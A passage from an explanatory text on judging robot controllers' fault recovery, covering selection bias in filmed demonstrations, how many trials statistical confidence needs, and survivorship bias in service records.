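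Demonstrations add limited evidence because developers choose which attempts to show. If a controller recovers from a certain fault 30 per cent of the time, developers who film five attempts have an 83 per cent chance of recording at least one success. Reporting every attempt would remove this problem, but a small number of attempts leaves much uncertainty. At 95 per cent confidence, ten recoveries in ten attempts are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 26 per cent, and showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 attempts without a failure. Developers also choose which faults to test, and a knee that locks at a convenient angle on a flat floor is only one of many ways in which a leg can fail.

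Records from robots in regular service would reduce this selection, because the robots would meet whatever faults, loads and floors their work involved. They would also capture months of wear, which a trial of a few minutes cannot. The controllers' own developers ran all the trials of the hand, the walking robots and the drones, mostly in laboratories, and their papers report no results from regular service. Service records could also be biased, since an operator who counted only the robots still running would leave out the worst failures.
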